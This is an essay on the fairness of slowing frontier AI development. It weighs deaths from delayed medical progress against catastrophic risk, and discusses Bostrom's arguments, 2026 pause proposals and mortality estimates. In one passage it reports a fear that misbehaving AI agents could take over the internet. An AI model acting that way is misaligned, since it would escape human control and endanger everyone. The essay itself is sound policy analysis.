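# Who bears the costs of slowing AI and who bears the risks of speeding it

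## The charge, the reply and the ideas they rest on

The dispute over whether companies and governments should slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is partly about danger and partly about fairness. Advanced AI may speed up medical progress and economic growth, but it may also cause disasters. Slower development would give researchers more time to prevent the disasters, but people who needed the benefits soon might die before they came. Faster development would bring the benefits sooner but leave everyone less protected if something went wrong. The dispute about fairness is over who would bear each burden and who has the right to impose it.

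Most proposals concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counts as frontier AI this year probably won't in two years. The same general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and help to plan a laboratory experiment, so a limit on how fast such models improve would affect all of these uses. *Superintelligence*, which nobody has built, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The largest hopes and the worst fears are about superintelligence, though some people in the field dislike the word. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said it "sounds like a marketing term" in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed.

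*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists dangers that include losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. An engineered plague could be catastrophic in this sense, but a wave of unemployment, however painful, normally would not be.

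### The charge

Suppose that advanced AI would help to cure cancer, heart disease and perhaps ageing, and that a slowdown would delay those cures by five years. A healthy forty-year-old with a good income would lose little, because that person would very probably still be alive when the cures came and able to pay for them. The same person would also benefit from any extra safety the slowdown brought. But many people who have advanced cancer today, are in their eighties, or are too poor to get even existing medicine would die before the cures came.

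Someone can make this charge without accusing anybody of bad faith or thinking the risks are imaginary. The charge holds only if the slowdown would delay treatments by enough to matter and the delay would hurt the sick, the old and the poor more than the added safety would help them.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made the charge most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that the held-back AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He thinks medicine is in the Stone Age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. In that passage he doesn't estimate the number of lives or subtract the people AI might kill. An early reply in Fortune (2023) pointed out that omission and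 asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The question was fair, but a slowdown could delay medical progress even if nobody wanted it to. If the best tools for biology turn out to be general-purpose frontier models, limits on those models will also limit biology research.

Andreessen also does not sort the dead by age, health or income, so he objects to the loss of life but makes no argument about fairness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes these distinctions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Using a timing model that counts only people now alive, he concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want superintelligence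 sooner than people who are comfortable as they are.

The two comparisons differ because refusing to play Russian roulette keeps a person safe, while refusing heart surgery leaves a patient still ill. Bostrom puts the deaths from going without superintelligence at 170,000 a day. That is roughly all deaths worldwide, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on the deaths a day's delay could cause than as a forecast.

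Dario Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness. Within four years, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a breakthrough turned that illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable, which implies that survival rose from about 50 to 95 in every hundred patients. Amodei said that whoever found the cure saved many people "but could have saved even more" by finding it earlier. The 2026 essay gives less detail, stating that the disease "was cured just a few years after his death", and adds that Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

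This is good evidence that the timing of a cure determines who lives. But it is not evidence about AI, and it does not show whether slower progress in frontier AI would delay the next cure.

Amodei told the story in 2025 to defend himself, not to criticize people who worry about AI. Critics had called him a "doomer", a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. He told Big Technology then that the purpose of warning about risks was "so that we don't have to slow down". Fourteen months later, in the essay that recalls his father's death, he also called for slower progress. The leaders of other large AI companies joined the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. So a person can know the harm of delay first-hand and still think some delay is worthwhile. That weakens the picture of safety advocates as people who have never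 waited for a cure. But it does not answer the charge, because the head of a large company can still expect to fare better in a slowdown than a patient who is dying now.

### The reply

A catastrophe would also harm the sick and the poor. An engineered epidemic would kill cancer patients along with everyone else, and a poor family would have fewer ways to escape it. A dying patient has fewer years to lose, but would also lose the hope of a cure, which was the reason for hurrying.

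The other half of the reply is that billions of people would share the danger, and nobody has asked their permission. In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he would want the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

The two halves, shared exposure and permission, can fail separately. If the danger turned out to be tiny, the point about shared exposure would lose most of its force, but the point about permission would keep more, because a surgeon who operates without asking does wrong even when the operation is worth the risk for the patient. However, nobody has asked the dying whether they agree to wait, so anyone who opposes speed for lack of consent has to explain why a slowdown doesn't need consent too.

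### Who pays, who is exposed, who may choose

In Bostrom's surgical comparison, the same patient consents to the operation, suffers if it comes too late, and dies if it goes wrong. With AI, different people may fill these roles. A retired farmer with heart failure may die because of a delay, her grandchildren may have the most years to lose in a catastrophe, and a few companies and governments may set the pace without consulting any of them.

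Who would lose from a slowdown is a factual question, though a hard one. The answer depends on which treatments and how much income would be postponed, for how long, and whom they would have reached. Who is exposed to a catastrophe is also a factual question, and it depends on how likely each kind of disaster is and whether it would affect everyone equally. These facts don't settle who has the right to decide. A company could be right about all the losses and risks and still have no right to decide for eight billion people. Nor does having that right ensure a correct decision, since even a legitimate world referendum could get the answer wrong.

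Much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others. When Andreessen calls slowing AI a form of murder, he counts the sick among those harmed by delay but leaves out the danger to which speed might expose them. People who observe that extinction would fall on everyone describe who is at risk, but not who would bear the burden of caution if the catastrophe was never going to come.

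### Counting people who do not yet exist

There is an older argument that makes nearly all of this beside the point, and it favours caution. It depends on whose interests count.

On an *impersonal* view, an outcome is worse if it contains less good, no matter who would have enjoyed it, so lives that never begin are a loss. On a *person-affecting* view, all that matters is what happens to people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. If a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy, some good is lost on the impersonal view, other things being equal. On the person-affecting view, the child's missing happiness is not a loss, because there is nobody who missed out on it.

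Two decades before the timing paper, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how much is at stake on the impersonal view. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at any one time. Dividing that number by the seconds in a century, roughly a human lifetime, gives more than ten trillion lives forgone for every second that settlement is delayed. If simulated minds count as well, the figure rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

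Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed, despite what looks like an overwhelming case for haste, because extinction would lose the whole future and not just the tiny fraction lost to a delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom estimated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

A simple version of the sum gives the same result. Say the future would be equally good in each of T years, and that humanity has a chance p of reaching it. Its expected value is p × T. Now wait d years, and use them to raise the chance by one percentage point. The value becomes (p + 0.01) × (T − d), and waiting breaks even when

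d = 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

With T at one billion years, d is at least ten million years, and longer if the initial chance of survival is low. By the same calculation, a five-year slowdown would need to cut the risk by only about five parts in a billion to make up for the delay.

For utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, Bostrom reduced the lesson to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Anyone who accepts the reasoning has no need to ask whom a slowdown harms, because the people who would die in those five years for lack of a treatment are too few to noticeably change the total.

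But the argument depends on three conditions. First, slowing AI must lower the risk. By the same reasoning, a slowdown that raised the risk even slightly, for instance by handing the lead to a careless developer, would be a disaster. Second, the catastrophe must ruin the long future. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, but AI systems that had displaced humanity might themselves be intelligent life from Earth. If their lives went well, an impartial utilitarian would see much less loss than the displaced people would. Third, one has to believe that failing to create a happy person is the same kind of loss as letting an existing person die, which many people do not believe.

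Bostrom saw in 2003 that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody alive at the time would live to benefit from the settlement of the galaxy, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then living. Bostrom placed that in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, as a very important concern but not one that overrides the rest. The conclusion changes if technology might arrive in time to extend the lives of people already alive, and Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of that below about 1%. Existing people then need to survive as well as humankind, so somebody who cares about them must weigh deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper's trade-off therefore already appears in a few paragraphs near the end of the 2003 essay, which readers remember for recommending safety.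 Häggström, who counts Bostrom's earlier work among the foundations of longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices), finds the 2026 paper's single-minded focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic.

The person-affecting view mostly does not protect even the next few generations, for a reason Bostrom gives in a footnote. Large policies change when people meet and conceive, so different sperm fertilise different eggs and different children are born. A child born in 2060 under a slowdown cannot complain that faster AI would have been better for her, because with faster AI she would not have existed. In practice, the view covers people now alive and those already in the womb.

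The present dispute is mostly about people alive today, partly because of the charge itself. A critic who says that safety advocates make the dying suffer for their fears will not be persuaded by hearing that the beneficiaries are 10^23 settlers of other stars, since that answer more or less concedes the complaint.

The other reason is timing. In 2003 Bostrom had to argue that the chance of life-extending technology arriving within a lifetime was high enough to consider. In 2026 Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and fears that within a year a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If either expectation is near the truth, speeding up or slowing down could add or remove decades from the lives of people already alive. The case for caution then doesn't depend on counting future generations, because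 the risk of eight billion deaths is reason enough to accept some delay. How much delay is justified depends on how far it lowers the risk and how many people die in the meantime whom faster progress would have saved.

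## Stating the proposal and what it is compared with

To say whom a slowdown would hurt or protect, we need to know which slowdown it is and what would happen otherwise (the *baseline*). Suppose one company holds back a model for six weeks. If a rival releases an equally good model in the meantime, patients lose almost nothing and the company's investors lose some sales. If the company had already planned to spend those weeks on other work, the delay neither harms anyone nor makes anyone safer. If every company in the world stopped for six weeks, some patients might wait longer for a treatment. People call all of these "slowing AI", and the proposals of 2026 vary even more widely.

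### What the 2026 proposals would slow

Anthropic has taken the mildest measures on its own. In November 2026 it delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's explanation. The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

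The company is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait doesn't stop anyone from using the model to study cancer. Pausing model launches, another step Lotz mentions, could affect patients sooner because it keeps a finished model from outside scientists.

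The calls AI company leaders made in September were broader and much vaguer. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz left open whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take the time they needed to make their models safe, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees would check that they did. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

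That hope is hard to reconcile with a limit he accepts. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals. In November he said that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies slowed down alone, they would probably use up the whole lead before gaining even one extra year. He can get the time he wants only if China slows down too or the lead grows. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for working towards both, through talks with China and continued limits on exports.

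Employees of frontier AI companies had asked for less. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. These tools could delay treatment only if someone used them.

Other proposals would make further development depend on what regulators find. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. Under such a law, a model could go ahead unless the government blocked it, whereas a licensing system requires approval first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a licensing bill from Sanders and Representative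 Greg Casar. It would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require approval before deployment. It would also permanently ban superintelligence.

Blocking and licensing would affect patients very differently. A power to block delays only the models that look dangerous, while the bill would also delay harmless advanced models until a department that doesn't yet exist had written its rules. In September, Cappelletti thought the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

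The most thorough proposal is a halt that covers every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out terms for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the limit would rule out new training at a scale that companies had already passed. To check compliance, inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

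| Proposal | What slows | For how long | Medical AI | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of one company's next model | At least six weeks | Existing models stay in use | Anthropic decides that security and alignment are good enough |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Two weeks per frontier model | Outside the wait | The calendar |
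| Company leaders' call for pacing | Growth in frontier capabilities | Open; Amodei hopes for a year or two | General models improve more slowly for medicine too | Safety work catches up, or a rival does |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced development, then unapproved deployment | Until federal rules exist; the superintelligence ban has no end | Reported terms depend on capability, not purpose | New rules end the pause; only a change in the law would end the ban |
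| International halt | Large training runs and some AI research | Potentially decades | Existing AI stays in use; small training runs remain legal | The risks are under control |

### Why a delay in training is not an equal delay in cures

Delaying a training run by six weeks can delay AI's capabilities by much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because Anthropic postponed the run but not its research, so the run will benefit from any improvements its staff make to their methods in the meantime.

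Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait if developers keep to it throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that a law could start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays can add up because the wait applies again each time a new model could help build its successor.

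These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and I would not lean on the difference between two days and four.

The ordering is easier to believe, because a short wait for every new model can matter more than a longer delay to one training run.

The length of the delay also depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A LessWrong reader called Archimedes asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to refining them anyway. If so, the six weeks would be close to no delay. Another reader replied that a chief executive who faked such a public promise would risk exposure by a whistleblower. That risk is a reason to doubt that the promise was deceitful, but a company can sincerely announce a delay that barely changes its plans.

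None of these figures measures a delay in cures. Lifland's estimate for the training delay concerns dangerous capabilities. Bostrom points out that new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to spread, so even very capable AI would probably not cut death rates quickly. But the trials would not shorten a delay caused by slowing AI. If AI finds a drug a year later and the trials still take eight years, patients get it a year later.

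Slowing AI delays a treatment by less if something else was already holding it up. If no hospital could have started the trial before June, finding the drug in May instead of March doesn't delay treatment. The delay is also shorter if an existing model, a rival's model or a human team would have found the drug at about the same time. A worldwide halt removes some of those alternatives, so it could delay treatment by close to its full length, while one company's delay could have almost no effect on patients.

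### Three kinds of pause and how they could backfire

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who carries them out. A leading developer can pause alone. If it is three months ahead, it can use up to three months for extra precautions and still be first. Anthropic's delay is roughly this kind of pause, although Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead now. He finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though this also means it can't last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

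A government moratorium can last longer, but more can go wrong with it. Badly written rules might delay useful applications, including ones that would help patients, while requiring paperwork that did nothing to reduce the real danger. Research might also move to less careful countries. If the moratorium exempted national security, research might move into the military, where the public would see less of it and alignment work might be worse.

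An international ban could close off those escape routes, but only if it were strictly enforced. Otherwise, development would continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate. Strict enforcement needs a powerful inspection system, which Bostrom fears could drift towards global totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. Bostrom also describes a more modest pause, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors confirm that the biggest computing centres are idle.

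Any of these pauses could lead to a sudden jump in AI capability afterwards if chips and algorithms kept improving while large training runs stopped. If those improvements doubled the effective computing power available for a run every year, the first new run after a five-year pause could use 32 times as much as the last one before it, and society would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms as well, which makes the halt more effective but brings more scientists under its rules.

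Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", but he gives no probabilities, so the length of the list doesn't make the case strong. Some of the dangers come from campaigning for a pause and would arise even if the campaign failed. Others depend on timing. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept one later, when researchers would have more advanced systems to study. Amodei gives a similar reason for changing his mind since 2023, when he thought models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

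### Whether a pause would end

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire ends with the possibility that a short pause becomes permanent. To show how this could happen in theory, he compares the decision to launch superintelligence to getting into cold water. A swimmer who means to go in keeps thinking "not yet". Governments could likewise postpone the launch each time the date came near.

This could happen even if nobody was inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are always middle-aged and healthy, and waiting twenty years suits people like them. After twenty years they are old and would like to go ahead, but a new group of healthy, middle-aged people has replaced them and prefers to wait another twenty. If this keeps repeating, the launch never happens, even though each group acts sensibly for itself.

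An essay posted on LessWrong in November 2026 also warns that a pause might never end, but the AI researcher Katja Grace thinks a permanent pause is unlikely. Competition between developers supports Grace's view. Bostrom himself expects that it would probably prevent endless postponement, and he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. The fear is therefore a weak objection to Anthropic's six weeks and a much stronger one to a worldwide halt, which would work by removing the competition.

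The intentions of the people who want a halt give some reassurance, but not much, that it would be temporary. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually. Scher and colleagues also want to postpone it rather than renounce it. But they would not decide when to restart, and Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a popular movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. The Sanders–Casar bill would make its ban permanent from the start, though a later Congress could repeal it.

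For many of the people in this dispute, it hardly matters whether a pause would eventually end. A thirty-year halt is effectively permanent for someone who is eighty. Showing that a pause would end some day answers the worry about humanity's future, but an old or very sick person needs to know whether it would end soon.

### Expiry dates, restart conditions and medical exemptions

If a pause has an expiry date, development resumes unless the pause's supporters win a decision to extend it. This protects patients from a pause that continues out of habit, but it could also let a dangerous project restart merely because the time has run out. A restart condition protects everyone from that risk by keeping development stopped until somebody shows that it is safe to go on.

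Expiry dates help only if renewal is in real doubt. A pause that lasts two years at a time, with an 80% chance of renewal at each vote, would last ten years on average and have about an 11% chance of lasting more than twenty. Under the same law, a 95% chance of renewal would raise the average to forty years and the chance of lasting more than twenty to about 60%. Amodei's proposed waiting period has a similar weakness, because a government agency could lengthen the initial 60 to 90 days substantially.

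Restart conditions are hard to write. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement from late 2025 that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, along with strong public support. The statement doesn't specify what share of scientists or voters would be enough, so a determined minority could say indefinitely that the condition had not been met. With a more precise test, developers might learn to pass it without making their systems safe. One compromise would be a fixed term that governments could extend only by naming a specific unsolved problem and the evidence that would show it had been solved.

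Governments could also let specialised biomedical systems continue during a pause. Under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, a laboratory could train a small model of protein structures without needing approval, but a very large biology model would fall under the same ban as a chatbot. Negotiators could set a higher limit for medical systems. This would compensate the sick, and better medicine would also lower everyone's risk of dying during the wait. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. A fifty-year delay would then carry about the same risk of death as a delay of nine and a half years does now, because five years would pass at today's rate and forty-five at a tenth of it.

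A medical exemption would need policing, though. A company might train a general-purpose model on biology papers and call it a medical system, and a model that is good at designing treatments may also be good at designing pathogens. Inspectors would have to test what a system could do rather than rely on its developer's stated purpose. Any exemption would also leave out some of the largest hoped-for benefits. Bostrom expects superintelligence to regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and to restore old people to youthful health. If narrower systems can't do these things, the people waiting for them will have to wait out the whole pause.

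## What delay costs the sick and the old

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which agrees with the official counts. *The top 10 causes of death* (World Health Organization, 2026) gives a total of 61 million for 2023. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) gives 60.1 million for the same year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which uses United Nations data, now gives 63 million for 2025, or about 172,600 a day.

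The total number of deaths is known, but it is hard to work out how many of them AI would have prevented, and how many of those would happen because of a slowdown.

### Who the 62 million are

About one death in thirteen is that of a child under five (4.67 million in 2023). At the other end of life, United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) reports that 17% of deaths in 1995 were at age 80 or over and expects the share to pass half by the late 2050s. Today's share lies somewhere in between. WHO's estimates for 2023 divide the deaths by cause:

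| Cause | Deaths in 2023 (millions) | Share of all deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ischaemic heart disease (blocked heart arteries) | 9.5 | 16% |
| Stroke | 6.8 | 11% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 | 6% |
| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 2.7 | 4% |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 | 3% |
| Diabetes | 2.0 | 3% |
| Lung and airway cancers | 1.8 | 3% |
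| Everything else | 32.5 | 53% |

Cancers together kill almost 10 million people a year and look small here only because WHO lists each type separately. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) also reports that most deaths worldwide have no usable record of their cause, so the figures are less exact than they look.

### Why the total is a ceiling

The number of deaths in a year is only an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay could cause, partly because many of these people did not die for lack of a discovery. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates that changing known risk factors, such as high blood sugar and excess weight, could prevent nearly half of all death and disability, according to the science news service Scimex. AI might still help, for instance by finding a cheaper drug for controlling weight. But doctors already know how to prevent many of these deaths, and a new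 discovery would not remove the obstacles to doing so.

For the very old, curing one disease also adds less time than one might expect. Suppose a woman in her eighties has a 10% chance of dying in a given year, known as her *mortality hazard*. If the hazard stayed at that level, she would live another ten years on average. Curing a disease that accounts for a tenth of the hazard would lower it to 9% and give her about one extra year, while a treatment for ageing that halved the whole hazard would give her ten. The real gains would be smaller, because the hazard rises with age. So the claim that delay hurts the old depends mostly on AI slowing ageing itself, which is much more speculative than a new cancer drug.

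Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, has argued that delaying major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people now alive. This assumes that a pause would delay medicine by ten years and that the delayed discoveries would be as important as the cures for ageing he has in mind.

Even on those assumptions, a billion deaths is too high an estimate. Ten years of deaths at the 2025 rate come to 630 million. The annual number will grow as the world's population ages, but on the UN projections in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025), it will not peak until 2100, at about 123 million. If it rises steadily until then, about 700 million people will die in the 2030s. A setback covering that decade could not cause a billion deaths even if the lost treatments would have prevented every death in it. If they would have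 prevented only a tenth, the setback would still cause 70 million deaths.

### From discovery to patient

A more useful estimate follows one treatment for one disease. Researchers first find something that looks promising in the laboratory. They then test it on people, usually in a small trial for safety, a larger one for signs that it works, and finally one big enough to compare it with existing care. Regulators then review the results, and hospitals have to adopt the treatment and find the money for it. In poor countries, this last step can take many more years.

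Suppose human researchers need ten more years to find a good treatment for lung cancer, and trials, approval and adoption take ten years after that. Frontier AI that made the research 25% faster would cut the first ten years to eight. Now suppose that AI arrives a year late. Researchers do the first year's work at the old pace and the remaining nine years' work in 7.2 years. They finish after 8.2 years, so patients get the treatment about ten weeks later than if the AI had arrived on time.

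If AI made the research ten times faster, the same calculation gives one year with AI on time and 1.9 years with AI a year late. Patients then lose almost eleven months. In general, if AI multiplies the speed of research by k, and at least a year of research remains, a year's delay to AI holds up the discovery by 1 − 1/k years. The ten years of trials and adoption follow in either case, so they do not change the answer. The number of deaths is then

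annual deaths from the disease × share the treatment averts × (1 − 1/k).

The high cases below use a tenfold speed-up, the slower end of Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. For dementia, the research takes twenty years at the human pace, and the stages after it take thirteen because the disease develops slowly and trials have to follow patients for longer.

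| Case | Deaths a year | Share averted | Speed-up | Years to wide use with AI on time | Deaths from a one-year AI delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lung cancer, low | 1.8 million | 5% | 1.25 times | 18 | 18,000 |
| Lung cancer, high | 1.8 million | 50% | 10 times | 11 | 810,000 |
| Dementia, low | 2.1 million | 2% | 1.25 times | 29 | 8,400 |
| Dementia, high | 2.1 million | 50% | 10 times | 15 | 945,000 |

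The annual death counts are data, but the other inputs are guesses chosen to cover the range a reasonable person might believe. For lung cancer, the estimated deaths from a delay range from 1% to 45% of the ceiling, which is the number of people who die of the disease in a period that long. If the same range applied to every cause of death, each day of delay would lead to between 1,700 and 77,000 deaths, though it surely doesn't apply to some causes, such as road crashes. The true number could also be close to zero if another developer supplied equally good AI on time or if nobody found a treatment at all.

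Averting half the deaths from a disease would be a remarkable success. Hepatitis C drugs cure about 95% of the patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to research listed with *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026). The drugs therefore cure about a third of all patients. People with lung cancer would probably seek a cure sooner than people with an infection that can go unnoticed for years, but they would still need a timely diagnosis and a way to pay.

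### How much faster could research go?

The share of deaths averted accounts for most of the gap between the low and high cases, but the speed-up also matters, and critics of Amodei's forecast focus on it. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a data center" working on biology. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, replied in an interview for the Center for Humane Technology that medicine already has enough intelligence, with more scientists than it can supply with laboratories and money for experiments. By some estimates, medical knowledge took fifty years to double in the 1950s and now doubles in 73 days, while the number of new treatments approved has stayed flat.

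That is a good reason to doubt that more ideas alone will produce more cures, but AI could also help scientists choose which ideas to test. Nine out of ten experimental cancer treatments fail in trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Building better cancer drugs*. If better choices raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long.

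AI needs data to choose better, though. Javorsky thinks biology, unlike physics and mathematics, has no set of basic rules from which a model could work out the rest. A model would have to learn from records instead, and useful ones are scarce. *The Patient Puzzle*, by the AI drug-discovery company Turbine, reports that only about 800 cases in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a leading cancer database, record the patient's molecular profile, treatment and outcome. More computing can't shorten the time needed to collect such records, because researchers have to wait five years to find out whether a patient survives that long.

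This waiting limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose half of all research time goes on growing cells, watching animals and following patients, and AI can shorten none of it. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, research would double in speed, and a year's delay to AI would delay results by at most six months. For the tenfold speed-up in the high cases, waiting could take up no more than a tenth of current research time. AI might get closer to that speed-up by making some experiments unnecessary or running many at once, but nobody has shown that it can do so across biology.

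Kelsey Piper, who debated the question with Demsas, is sceptical for a related reason. Language models do best at tasks where someone can check the answer, but much of the work of curing cancer isn't like that. A model can test a computer program in seconds, but nobody can tell as quickly whether a drug will help a patient live longer.

Ethics also limits how fast trials can go. Researchers could learn faster by giving an untested drug to ten thousand people at once, but they would harm all of them if it turned out to be poisonous, so they start with a few volunteers. Trials also teach researchers about the disease and how the drug acts on it. For that reason, Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* rejects some optimists' expectation that AI will design drugs so reliably that trials become a formality. Without trials, the AI would lose some of the data it needs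 to design the next drug.

Still, custom and a shortage of money account for part of the usual timetable. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within weeks, and regulators authorised some of them before the end of 2020, after large trials. Governments had paid for manufacturing in advance, and the virus was so common that the trials produced results quickly. Dementia trials couldn't go that fast, but the example shows that people can shorten the later stages if they want to badly enough, with or without better AI.

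Javorsky also worries about where the money goes. She puts spending on the race to superintelligence at more than $540 billion in 2026, against $7.2 billion for the US National Cancer Institute, and says venture funding for biotechnology is at a ten-year low. If AI is drawing money away from laboratories, racing ahead does medical harm that Barnett's estimate leaves out. But slowing AI would not automatically return the money to them, because investors who gave up on data centres might buy property instead.

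### AI-designed drugs in trials

Trials in people are the best test of whether AI is improving a drug's chances of success, and the results so far are mixed. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. The company had used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. The trial gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air in a single breath than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 people, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug helped anyone live longer.

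The same year, another company, Recursion, gave up on a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. It had picked out the drug, an existing compound, through AI-assisted screening. Brain scans from an early trial hinted at a benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm it. Drugs usually fail this way, and AI did not prevent it here. The psychologist and AI critic Marcus makes a similar point about cancer deaths in *F Cancer*, writing that AI was supposed to change things, "But so far it hasn't."

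But both drugs came from specialised systems and entered development before today's best general-purpose models existed. Rentosertib's results and Recursion's failure are therefore weak evidence about whether slowing frontier models would deprive patients of a treatment.

Specialised tools have also produced the clearest gains in finding cancer early. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, using AI to read mammograms reduced the number of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds by 12%. Early detection matters because nearly all breast cancer patients survive for five years if the tumour has not spread, but only about a third do once it has reached distant parts of the body. A slowdown that covered only frontier models would not restrict tools like these.

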